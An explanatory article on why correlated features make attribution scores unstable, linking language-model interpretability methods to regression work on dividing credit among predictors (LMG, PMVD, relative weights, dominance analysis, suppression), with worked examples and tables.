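# How correlated features make attributions unstable in language model interpretability

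## What an attribution is and how correlation unsettles it

An attribution is a number that represents how much one feature contributed to a machine learning model's output or behaviour. A feature can be anything that might contribute, such as a word in a prompt, a direction in a model's internal state, or a column in a spreadsheet. Researchers compute attributions to find out why a credit model rejected an applicant, or which internal parts of a language model make it refuse a request.

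Attributions can become unstable when features are correlated, meaning that their values vary together over the data. If income and savings rise and fall together, the data provide little evidence about which of them should get credit for a prediction. The split can then depend on a detail as minor as the random seed used in training. The shares of credit may change size, swap rank or flip sign while the predictions hardly change. Statisticians have long known this about regression, and the same arithmetic appears in the tools that researchers use on language models.

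### What receives the credit in a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

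$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself. A sum like this invites bookkeeping, since each term has an obvious claim to a share of the result. Many researchers go further and split the activations into directions that each stand for a concept, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with $\phi_i$ the direction and $\alpha_i$ its strength on a given input. Barez and colleagues treat that picture as a useful approximation with plenty of counterexamples.

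Three kinds of attribution score are common. An input attribution scores each token in the input text. Integrated gradients, a common method, moves the input in a straight line from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. If the model is smooth enough, the scores sum to the difference between its outputs on the real text and on the baseline.

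Even without correlated features, an attribution score is meaningful only once its user has stated which output it explains, which features may receive credit and what stays fixed. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that the words a model has already generated are inputs to its next word. In a test on 120 questions, those generated words received 29% of the credit for the next token and the question received 25%. These scores explain what helped to predict the next token, given everything before it, rather than what in the prompt shaped the answer, so they don't show that the question mattered less than the model's own words.

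Probe weights are the next kind of attribution. A probe is a simple, usually linear, model trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations $h$. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, so every coordinate of $h$ gets a weight, which can be read as a measure of how much that coordinate contributes to the prediction. Probes are often plain logistic regressions, so correlated predictors affect their weights as they would in any other regression, and the large weights may not show where the network keeps the property.

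The last kind is the importance of a latent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a latent is one unit of that dictionary. A latent is zero on most inputs. When it fires, it adds its direction to the sum, scaled by how strongly it fires. Its importance is the change in the model's output when a researcher deletes that term. Here the features themselves are learned, so training the SAE again can change both the latents and their scores.

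### Three meanings of "correlated"

People use "correlated" for at least three relations between the parts of a model, each of which can occur without the other two. The values of two features may vary together over the data. Two directions may overlap, which researchers measure by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Or two components may do the same job, so that one can replace the other.

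In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the clearest example of features related only by their correlated values. They trained tiny networks to compress several input features into fewer dimensions and then recover each one. In one experiment, the features came in pairs whose members were always active together, much as fur and ears appear together in photographs of animals. Given two such pairs and two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles, so their directions didn't overlap. Neither member could replace the other, because the network had to recover the strength of each, and those strengths varied independently when the pair was active.

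The same toy networks also show the reverse, that independent features can have overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five independent, equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and again only two dimensions. The network arranged the five feature directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, because two dimensions can't fit five orthogonal directions.

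Two latents can do the same job without firing together or having similar directions. For example, one latent might fire on the English word "dog" and another on the French "chien". They would never fire on the same token, and their directions could be at right angles, yet later layers would respond identically to both. Real cases are less clear-cut. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of models that place pictures and captions in one shared space. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found one latent that picked out the object in pictures and another that picked it out in captions. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, about halfway between identical (0) and at right angles (1).

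Cosine similarity is easy to compute because it needs only the weights, so it is often tempting to use it in place of the other relations. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano et al., 2026) tests this substitution in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The candidates were cases where a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the next MLP's output jointly predicted a third latent just after that MLP. Deleting the MLP latent's contribution moved the third latent by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 cases, and in 88% of those neither source latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. Where the MLP latent's cosine with the target did reach 0.7, about 70% of candidates passed the deletion test. In the larger Gemma-3-4B, the share of passing cases where neither cosine reached 0.7 fell to 54%, though that check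 covered only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates. It seems that a high cosine is decent evidence for a causal link, but a low one is poor evidence against it. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether two latents fire on the same tokens, which is the relation that regression theory is about.

### Two predictors, worked by hand

Take two predictors $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a target $y$, all standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The predictors correlate with each other at $r_{12} = 0.9$, and with the target at $r_1 = 0.6$ and $r_2 = 0.5$. Linear regression picks the weights that minimise the mean squared error of $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ as a prediction of $y$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

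$$\beta_1 + r_{12}\beta_2 = r_1, \qquad r_{12}\beta_1 + \beta_2 = r_2.$$

Multiply the right-hand equation by $r_{12}$, subtract it from the left-hand one, and $\beta_2$ drops out:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_{12} r_2}{1 - r_{12}^2} = \frac{0.6 - 0.45}{0.19} = 0.79.$$

By symmetry, $\beta_2 = (0.5 - 0.54)/0.19 = -0.21$.

So $x_2$ gets a negative weight, even though $y$ tends to rise with $x_2$ across all cases. The weight is correct, because among cases with the same $x_1$, those with a higher $x_2$ tend to have a slightly lower $y$. But reading the minus sign as the overall relationship between $x_2$ and $y$ gets the direction wrong.

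If $r_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and nothing else changes, the weights become 0.51 and 0.11, so $\beta_2$ changes sign and $\beta_1$ shrinks by over a third. Yet $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the regression explains, falls only from 0.368 to 0.362. The old weights still explain 0.343 of the variance in the new data, so the two models would be hard to tell apart by accuracy alone.

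The reason becomes visible if one adds the two equations and then subtracts them:

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{1 + r_{12}}, \qquad \beta_1 - \beta_2 = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{1 - r_{12}}.$$

The sum of the weights has 1.9 in its denominator and changes only from 0.58 to 0.61. The difference has 0.1 in its denominator, which magnifies any change in $r_1 - r_2$ tenfold, so it drops from 1.0 to 0.4. The data therefore constrain the pair's combined contribution well but hardly constrain how to divide it between the two features.

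Statisticians summarise the damage with the variance inflation factor, which for two predictors is

$$\frac{1}{1 - r_{12}^2} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} = 5.3.$$

The variance inflation factor measures how many times larger the sampling variance of a weight is than it would be with uncorrelated predictors, given the same noise and amount of data. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor, about 2.3. With 100 data points, the standard error on each weight is roughly 0.19 instead of 0.08. If the true value of $\beta_2$ is $-0.21$, about one sample in eight will give a positive estimate. The factor rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1, from 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 to 50 at 0.99.

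With more than two predictors, the $R^2$ from regressing one predictor on all the others replaces $r_{12}^2$. A feature can therefore be nearly redundant without correlating strongly with any single other feature. For example, if an eleventh feature is the sum of ten uncorrelated features of equal variance, it correlates at only 0.32 with each of them, but the ten together reproduce it exactly, so its variance inflation factor is infinite. In a dictionary with thousands of latents, a search for strongly correlated pairs would miss this kind of redundancy.

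### Four tests of stability

Each of these tests changes one thing and then computes the attribution again.

1. Refit: train the same kind of model on the same data and the same features, with a new random seed.
2. Add a correlated feature: put in a feature that varies with one already there.
3. Ablate one: keep the model fixed, remove one feature's contribution or replace it with a reference value such as its mean, and measure what happens to the output and to the scores of the other features.
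4. Resample: draw new data from the same source.

The small regression responds differently to each of these changes. A new seed doesn't affect the weights, because least squares has a single solution unless the predictors are perfectly correlated. More flexible models lack this guarantee. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of them. Adding a feature to the regression changes the weights substantially. The weight on $x_2$ is 0.5 when it is the only predictor and $-0.21$ once $x_1$ is added. Resampling can produce a change like the one from $r_2 = 0.5$ to $r_2 = 0.56$. Ablating $x_1$ leaves the weight on $x_2$ unchanged, because a linear model simply adds its terms. In a language model, later layers respond to the output of earlier ones, so ablating one feature can also change the scores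 of the others.

Adding a correlated feature to a prompt can be as simple as saying the same thing twice, and it requires no retraining. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which measures how much redundant text splits the credit. The paper also reports modest changes in ranking when the prompt is paraphrased, and explains them as real changes in how the parts of the prompt depend on each other. This explanation is reasonable, since an attribution can change without being wrong. But a reader couldn't tell a real change from instability by the scores alone.

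### Ablating a feature and refitting without it

There are two ways to find out what a feature is worth by taking it away. One is to ablate it in the fixed model. The other is to drop it from the data and train again. With correlated features the answers can be far apart, and Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, work out by how much in the linear case. For standardised predictors, replacing $x_1$ with its mean raises the squared error by $\beta_1^2$. Dropping $x_1$ and refitting raises it by only $\beta_1^2(1 - r_{12}^2)$. The variance inflation factor is exactly the ratio of the two. Applied to the worked example, the formulas give:

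| | $r_2 = 0.50$ | $r_2 = 0.56$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.79 and −0.21 | 0.51 and 0.11 |
| $R^2$ of the full model | 0.368 | 0.362 |
| Added error, ablating $x_1$ | 0.623 | 0.255 |
| Added error, refitting without $x_1$ | 0.118 | 0.049 |
| Added error, ablating $x_2$ | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Added error, refitting without $x_2$ | 0.008 | 0.002 |

In the $r_2 = 0.50$ column, ablating $x_1$ lowers the explained variance by 0.623, which is more than the full model explained. The remaining model predicts $-0.21 x_2$, which is worse than always predicting the average because $x_2$ rises with the target. Refitting gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.5 and recovers most of the drop.

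Both numbers are correct. The 0.623 measures how heavily this fitted model relies on $x_1$, and the 0.118 measures how much information $x_1$ adds about the target beyond what $x_2$ provides. Gao and colleagues' statement that ablation overestimates importance is right about predictive value in the world but doesn't bear on how much the model relies on a feature. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) likewise say in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that an attribution can faithfully describe a model's reliance on a variable and still misstate that variable's predictive value in the population.

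Ablation has a further problem in nonlinear models. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines a closely related method, which shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and leaves the rest in place. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data will contain pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for cases unlike anything in its training data. In the paper's simulation, five of ten features had the same true coefficient, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated two above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient, while linear regression kept the right order. The inflated scores came from how the flexible models extrapolate into regions with no data.

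Language models are among the most flexible models, so the same worry applies to deleting a latent that normally fires alongside others. The resulting activations may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Refitting is seldom practical, because retraining a large model for every feature would take far too much compute, and a latent can't be left out of the training data the way a column can. For the language model itself, researchers can therefore usually compute only the ablation number. Linear probes take little compute to train, so a researcher who studies probe weights can compute both numbers.

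## How regression research divides credit among correlated predictors

Ablating a predictor and refitting the model without it give two different measures of its importance, and regression researchers have proposed about ten more. Grömping (2015) reviews them in *Variable importance in regression models* and notes that people in separate fields kept reinventing the same ones. The choice hardly matters when the predictors are uncorrelated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the worked example had a correlation of 0, with their correlations with the target unchanged. Squaring the weights, squaring the correlations with the target, and comparing $R^2$ with and without a predictor would all give 0.36 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, which add up to the model's $R^2$ of 0.61. With the actual correlation of 0.9, $R^2$ is only 0.368, and the methods divide it differently.

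Dividing credit among correlated predictors is difficult partly because "importance" has several meanings. For someone choosing an intervention, it means how much the target would change if they changed a predictor. It can also mean how much a predictor contributes to the target's average level, which can be calculated by multiplying the predictor's weight by its mean. Most of the literature is about a third meaning, how much of the target's variation each predictor accounts for.

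### Alone or last

The simplest method credits each predictor with the $R^2$ of a regression on that predictor alone, which is its squared correlation with the target. This gives 0.36 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. The sum, 0.61, is more than the 0.368 that the full model explains, because both values include the variance that the two predictors explain in common.

The opposite approach is to enter a predictor last and count only the $R^2$ that it adds to a model containing all the others. This is the predictor's unique contribution, and it equals the drop in $R^2$ when the model is refitted without that predictor. It is 0.118 for $x_1$ and 0.008 for $x_2$. These sum to 0.127, so about two thirds of the explained variance is credited to neither predictor. Statisticians call a predictor's importance by itself marginal and its importance given all the others conditional, and many of their disagreements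 about importance arise because they prefer different ones.

Commonality analysis reports the leftover part without assigning it to anyone. For two predictors the shared part is

$$R^2 - 0.118 - 0.008 = 0.242.$$

With more predictors, every possible combination of them has its own part, so $p$ predictors give $2^p - 1$ parts, or 1,023 for ten. Some parts can be negative, which happens with suppressors (predictors that help by cancelling noise in others).

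Giving each predictor a single number requires dividing up the shared 0.242. Entering the predictors one at a time is a crude way to do this, because the first one entered gets the whole shared part. So $x_1$ gets 0.36 if it is entered first and 0.118 if it is entered second. Grömping shows how much the order can matter, using data on fertility in 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. One of the five predictors, the percentage of army draftees who got the best mark in an exam, received 72.5% of the explained variance when the predictors were entered in one order and 2.6% in the reverse order.

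### The product measure

In 1960, Hoffman proposed another way to divide credit, which multiplies each standardised weight by the predictor's correlation with the target. Pratt later defended it with a set of axioms. The products always add up to $R^2$ because $R^2 = \beta_1 r_1 + \beta_2 r_2$. In the example they are $0.79 \times 0.6 = 0.474$ for $x_1$ and $-0.21 \times 0.5 = -0.105$ for $x_2$.

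So $x_1$ gets credit for more variance than the whole model explains, and $x_2$ gets a negative amount. Grömping and many others reject the measure because a negative share of variance is hard to interpret. Its defenders treat a negative share as a warning that the case is abnormal and that researchers should find out why before ranking the predictors. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018) reply that Grömping's criticism contains several flaws, and the dispute continues.

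*A Theory of Attribution* (Feldman, 2007) shows how one predictor's negative share can inflate the share of a correlated predictor. Its example uses a 1969 survey of 601 married people about infidelity, in which age and years married correlate at 0.78. A covariance decomposition, which is the same as the product measure in linear regression, assigned −10% of the explained variance to age and 39% to years married. When Feldman dropped age from the model, the share for years married fell to 25%.

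### Averaging over every order

If the order of entry is arbitrary, one can try every order and take the average. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold suggested this in 1980, and their measure goes by the initials LMG. With two predictors there are only two orders:

$$\text{LMG}(x_1) = \frac{0.360 + 0.118}{2} = 0.239, \qquad \text{LMG}(x_2) = \frac{0.250 + 0.008}{2} = 0.129.$$

Each predictor keeps its unique contribution and gets half of the shared 0.242. For $p$ predictors, the formula is

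$$\text{LMG}(x_i) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[R^2(S \cup \{i\}) - R^2(S)\right],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other predictors. This is the Shapley value from game theory, with predictors as the players and $R^2$ as the payoff that a team of them can earn, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. The payoff doesn't have to be $R^2$. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) extends the idea to a family of models that includes logistic regression, the usual form of a probe.

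LMG makes correlated predictors look more alike. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), works out what it gives $x_1$ in terms of the weights:

$$\beta_1^2 + \beta_1\beta_2 r_{12} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\beta_2^2 - \beta_1^2\right) r_{12}^2.$$

The last term moves credit from the predictor with the larger weight to the one with the smaller weight, and it moves more credit as the correlation rises. In the example, it reduces $x_1$'s credit by 0.234.

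With two predictors, as in this example, all the measures so far rank the one that correlates more strongly with the target first, and they differ only in how much more credit they give it. They can disagree about the ranking when there are three or more predictors.

### Dominance analysis

An average can conceal a lot of variation between the models that went into it. Budescu's dominance analysis, from 1993, therefore also looks at the individual comparisons. Azen and Budescu (2006), in *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models*, describe the method as comparing how much $R^2$ two predictors add across all subset models. There are three levels of dominance:

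- Complete dominance: A adds more than B to every model that contains neither of them.
- Conditional dominance: A adds more than B on average at every model size, though perhaps not in every model.
- General dominance: A adds more than B when one averages over the sizes as well. This average is the LMG share.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but the two weaker forms can hold without complete dominance. In a worked example from the documentation of *dominanceanalysis*, an R package, five test scores predict general intelligence. Reading has the largest average contribution, 0.152, against 0.091 for picture completion. But if the model already contains vocabulary, picture completion adds 0.125 and reading adds only 0.077, presumably because reading and vocabulary carry much of the same information. Reading dominates picture completion conditionally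 and generally, but not completely, so whether reading matters more depends on what else is in the model.

Grömping is lukewarm about the finer levels and would rather see effort go into building a better model than into analyzing a crude one in more detail.

### Relative weights

Computing LMG requires fitting a regression for every subset of predictors, which for 30 predictors is over a billion regressions. Johnson's relative weights, published in 2000, avoid this by replacing the predictors with uncorrelated approximations, dividing the credit among those, and then reassigning it to the original predictors.

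The stand-ins $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the uncorrelated variables closest to the original predictors in the least-squares sense. In the example, $z_1$ correlates at 0.85 with $x_1$ and 0.53 with $x_2$, while $z_2$ correlates at 0.53 with $x_1$ and 0.85 with $x_2$. Because the stand-ins are uncorrelated, their shares of $R^2$ are unambiguous. Each share is the stand-in's squared correlation with the target, 0.310 for $z_1$ and 0.058 for $z_2$, and the two add up to $R^2$.

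Stopping here would give a measure of its own, which Gibson proposed in 1962, but at high correlations $z_1$ is a poor substitute for $x_1$. Johnson's last step returns the credit in proportion to the squared correlations between stand-ins and predictors. So $x_1$ gets 72% of the credit of $z_1$ and 28% of that of $z_2$:

$$0.718 \times 0.310 + 0.282 \times 0.058 = 0.239.$$

This is exactly the LMG share, and with two predictors it always is. With three or more, relative weights only approximate LMG.

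In 2014 Thomas and colleagues criticised the theory behind the last step and recommended that people stop using the method. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, defend it as one of many possible approximations to LMG and argue that it should be judged by how close it comes to LMG's results. They simulated problems with three to ten predictors, using at least 10,000 correlation matrices for each number of predictors and 100 targets for each matrix. They compared the method's ranking of the predictors with LMG's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau fell from 0.94 with three predictors to 0.88 with ten, where the two methods order about 6% of predictor pairs differently.

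The choice of stand-ins mattered a great deal. When Chang and Chen instead used principal components, which are also uncorrelated, tau was close to zero. They also found that when all the predictors share one strong component, relative weights pull every share towards the average, giving strong predictors too little credit and weak ones too much. They call this the levelling problem. With ten predictors, it becomes serious when the common component carries about half of their total variance. Beyond that point, an older method of returning credit from the stand-ins to the predictors did better, though it did badly when a few predictors were nearly redundant.

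### Which requirement each measure breaks

Grömping's 2015 review lists twelve requirements that people have placed on importance measures. Most are easy to meet, and the arguments are mainly about three: shares should add up to $R^2$, no share should be negative, and a predictor with a regression weight of zero should get no credit (known as exclusion).

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Adds up to $R^2$ | Never negative | Exclusion |
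|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ alone | 0.360 | 0.250 | no | yes | no |
| $R^2$ added last | 0.118 | 0.008 | no | yes | yes |
| Squared weight | 0.623 | 0.044 | no | yes | yes |
| Product measure | 0.474 | −0.105 | yes | no | yes |
| LMG | 0.239 | 0.129 | yes | yes | no |
| Relative weights | 0.239 | 0.129 | yes | yes | no |
| Feldman's PMVD | 0.344 | 0.024 | yes | yes | yes |

LMG violates exclusion. If $r_2$ were 0.54 in the example, $\beta_2$ would be exactly zero and $x_2$ would add nothing to a model containing $x_1$. LMG would still give $x_2$ 0.146 of the $R^2$ of 0.36, or about 40%.

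Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) is the only known measure that meets all three requirements. It also averages over orders, but some orders count for more than others. The weight of an order is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{p-1} \frac{1}{R^2 - R^2_{(i)}},$$

where $R^2_{(i)}$ is what the first $i$ predictors in that order explain together. Orders that explain most of the variance early therefore get most of the weight. In the example, the order with $x_1$ first leaves 0.008 for later and the order with $x_2$ first leaves 0.118, so their weights are 0.934 and 0.066. The share of $x_1$ is then $0.934 \times 0.360 + 0.066 \times 0.118 = 0.344$. If $x_2$ added nothing last, the order with $x_1$ first would get all the weight and $x_2$ would get no credit.

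Feldman also gives an axiomatic argument that narrows the choice to these two. Feldman assigns each order of the predictors a probability of being the correct ranking by importance. Suppose that adding a predictor with no overlap with the others must not change their relative order, that labels don't matter, and that the formula has a reasonably simple form. Then only the Shapley value (LMG) and the proportional value (PMVD) remain. The choice between them depends on whether we require some credit for any predictor that explains something in at least one order, which gives LMG, or require exclusion, which gives PMVD. No measure can satisfy both axioms when a predictor correlates with the target but has a weight of zero.

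Whether exclusion is a good requirement depends on how the predictors are causally related, which the regression alone can't reveal. Suppose rain raises crop yields only by wetting the soil. A regression that includes soil moisture will give rainfall a weight of zero, but giving rainfall zero credit would be absurd, because more rain would mean a larger harvest. Now suppose that wet soil also makes mushrooms grow. Mushroom counts will get a weight of zero too, and here zero credit is reasonable, because planting mushrooms would do nothing for the crops. Grömping's 2007 paper makes this argument with two causal diagrams that imply the same regression.

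I think it follows that exclusion is right for questions about prediction and unsafe for questions about causes.

 Feldman comes close to conceding this, by showing that within the same axioms LMG is the only measure that credits indirect effects.

### Adding an exact copy

A harsh test of any measure is to put the same predictor into the regression twice. The copy contains no new information, so $R^2$ stays at 0.368. With a copy of $x_1$ in the example, the measures give:

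| Measure | $x_1$ | Copy of $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ alone | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| $R^2$ added last | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Product measure | 0.474 for the pair, in any split | | −0.105 |
| LMG | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.089 |
| Relative weights | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.084 |
| PMVD | 0.344 for the pair, in a split that varies | | 0.024 |

The row for relative weights is for a copy with a small amount of independent noise, because the stand-ins aren't uniquely defined when the copy is exact. PMVD also requires taking a limit as the noise goes to zero.

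Once the copy is included, the variance that $x_1$ adds when entered last falls from the largest of any predictor to zero, because the copy already supplies the same information. Someone who relied only on this measure would discard both $x_1$ and its copy and lose a third of the explained variance. Commonality analysis handles the copy best. The 0.118 that was unique to $x_1$ is now shared by $x_1$ and its copy, the 0.242 that $x_1$ and $x_2$ shared is now common to all three predictors, and $x_2$ keeps its unique 0.008.

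With a copy of $x_1$ in the regression, the weights are no longer unique. Any two weights for $x_1$ and its copy that add up to 0.79 fit equally well, such as 0.79 and 0, or 10 and −9.21. The product measure is calculated from these weights, so it isn't unique either.

LMG splits the credit evenly between the twins, which seems fair, but it also gives them more in total. Together they get 0.279, where $x_1$ alone had 0.239, and the difference comes out of the share of $x_2$. The reason is that LMG divides the shared part by headcount. With $k$ identical versions of $x_2$ in the model, $x_1$ would get

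$$0.118 + \frac{0.242}{k+1}.$$

At $k = 3$ this is 0.179, and the three versions of $x_2$ together get 0.190. So duplicating the weaker predictor twice puts its group ahead.

Before the copy was added, $x_1$ completely dominated $x_2$. Afterwards, $x_2$ adds 0.008 to the model containing only the copy, while $x_1$ adds nothing. As a result, $x_1$ no longer dominates $x_2$ completely or conditionally, only generally.

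PMVD keeps $x_2$'s share at 0.024, but its split between the twins is unstable. If the copy is slightly noisy and has a true weight of zero, $x_1$ keeps all 0.344. If the two have equal weights, they get 0.172 each. Exclusion doesn't determine the split, because Feldman doesn't require it when two or more predictors add nothing when entered last. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) found the same contrast for near-copies, using a closely related proportional measure. As the correlation between two inputs became extreme, Shapley shares approached half each, while the proportional measure gave everything to the input with the larger coefficient. The paper describes this as a clearer ranking, but the coefficients there were known. Real data hardly constrain the difference between the weights of two near-copies, so the input that gets the credit could change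 from sample to sample.

### How stable the rankings are

The worked example already suggests how the two averaging measures respond to small changes in the data. Here $r_2$ rises in two steps of 0.06, while $r_1$ stays at 0.6:

| $r_2$ | LMG for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | PMVD for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.239 and 0.129 | 0.344 and 0.024 |
| 0.56 | 0.204 and 0.158 | 0.347 and 0.015 |
| 0.62 | 0.185 and 0.209 | 0.085 and 0.309 |

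The PMVD shares barely change at the first step and nearly reverse at the second, while the LMG shares change gradually. Both rankings flip when $r_2$ passes $r_1$, but the two LMG shares are similar at that point, so a reader would be less likely to have put much weight on their original order.

Grömping's 2007 simulations show the same pattern. They used four predictors, a range of correlations and seven sets of true weights, with 500 simulated datasets for each setting. PMVD shares varied clearly more than LMG shares when the predictors were positively correlated. PMVD did better for predictors whose true weight was zero, and slightly better at moderate negative correlations, but these advantages were typically much smaller than its disadvantages. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) likewise lists narrow confidence intervals for LMG and wide ones for PMVD when predictors are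 correlated. Grömping's 2015 review describes a similar trade-off in random forests, where the variants whose importance scores are closer to the conditional view also give scores that vary more.

Resampling real data gives a sense of how stable a ranking of predictors is. The documentation of *dominanceanalysis* includes a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original data with replacement, for a regression of employees' overall ratings on six predictors. How well the company handled complaints had the largest average contribution (0.371) and stayed ahead of the runner-up, opportunities to learn (0.156), in 97 of 100 samples. Learning ranked ahead of raises (0.120) in only 68, so two of these samples picked at random would disagree about that pair about 44% of the time. Complete dominance was even less stable. Learning completely dominated raises in the original data, but in only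 32 of the 100 samples. The documentation recommends at least 1,000 samples for precise results, but the difference between 97 and 68 is too large to be explained by the small number of samples.

Even a wide gap in shares can leave the ranking of predictors uncertain. In Feldman's analysis of marital happiness, from the same survey, PMVD gave years married 59% of the explained variance and education 16%, but the bootstrap probability that years married really ranked higher was only somewhat above 85%. LMG, in turn, is sensitive to the choice of predictors in these data. When Feldman left out age, the LMG share of years married rose from 35% to 51%.

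Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow. In some of Grömping's simulations, intervals for LMG missed the true value up to about twice as often as they should have.

### What remains in dispute

Grömping predicted in a 2015 review that "there will never be an agreed unique allocation of importances" for correlated predictors. Still, most researchers want non-negative shares that add up to $R^2$, and hardly anyone accepts a division that depends on an arbitrary order of entry. Different measures also often rank the same predictor first. In the Swiss data, education ranked first under every measure that didn't depend on order, but its share was 46% under LMG and 64% under PMVD.

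Grömping recommends LMG for most purposes, relative weights as a substitute when there are too many predictors, and PMVD for those who prefer the conditional view. Grömping also suggests reporting how much of each predictor's solo $R^2$ is missing from its LMG share. For the Swiss exam results, the LMG share was 19% of the variance in fertility and the missing part was 21%. The LMG share alone wouldn't show that more than half of what the exam results explained by themselves had gone to other predictors.

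Better estimates won't resolve the disagreement about exclusion, because it is about what people want to know. Some statisticians doubt that dividing credit among predictors is worthwhile at all. Ehrenberg titled a 1990 article "The unimportance of relative importance", and Grömping grants that a proper causal model is far more useful where one is available. Without one, a predictor with a high share is a natural candidate for intervention. Even then, the result of intervening may be surprising, because intervening on one predictor can change its correlations with the others, and the shares depend on those correlations.

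## Suppression: weight on features unrelated to the target

In the worked example, $x_2$ gets a negative weight although it correlates positively with the target. A suppressor can get a large weight even if it has no correlation with the target, because it helps cancel noise in another feature. Researchers disagree about whether it is an error for an attribution method to credit a suppressor.

### Types of suppression

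According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), the psychologist Paul Horst described in 1941 how a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve a prediction because it correlates with the other predictors. The effect is called suppression because the variable suppresses irrelevant variance in those predictors. Suppose a written test of mechanical skill also rewards fast reading, which makes no difference to repairing engines. Reading speed won't predict who becomes a good mechanic, but subtracting some of it from the test scores will give a better measure of mechanical skill.

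Conger widened the definition in 1974. On this account a suppressor is any variable that increases another variable's predictive validity, measured by its regression weight, when it enters the equation. With two standardised predictors, $x_2$ is a suppressor for $x_1$ if $\beta_1$ is larger than $r_1$, which is the weight $x_1$ would have alone. The definition covers three types:

| Type | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_{12}$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $R^2$ |
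|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.48 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.368 |
| Reciprocal | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Classical suppression is Horst's case. The suppressor explains nothing alone, but adding it raises $R^2$ from 0.36 to 0.48.

In negative suppression, the suppressor correlates positively with the target but gets a negative weight. The worked example is barely of this type. When all the correlations are positive, $\beta_1$ exceeds $r_1$ exactly when $r_2$ is below $r_{12} r_1$, which is 0.54 here. Suppression therefore occurs at $r_2 = 0.50$ but not at 0.56.

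Reciprocal suppression occurs when two predictors both correlate positively with the target and negatively with each other. Each one cancels noise in the other, so they explain more variance together than the sum of what they explain separately. In one example, they jointly explain 64% of the target's variance, twice that sum.

The argument in machine learning is almost entirely about classical suppressors, because only they have no relation to the target.

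### Suppressors, confounders and mediators

Adding a confounder or a mediator to a regression also changes the weights of the other predictors. What separates the three is the causal structure:

| Role of $x_2$ | Causal structure | Correlation of $x_2$ with $y$ | Effect on the weight of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | $x_2$ affects both $x_1$ and $y$ | usually yes | usually shrinks |
| Mediator | $x_1$ affects $x_2$, which affects $y$ | usually yes | usually shrinks |
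| Classical suppressor | $y$ and $x_2$ both affect $x_1$ | none | grows |

In the last row, $x_1$ is a collider, meaning a variable with two causes. Two independent causes become dependent once we know the value of their common effect. If a patient with high blood pressure is young, age can't explain the reading, so illness becomes more likely, even if the illness is equally common at all ages. *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore treats suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

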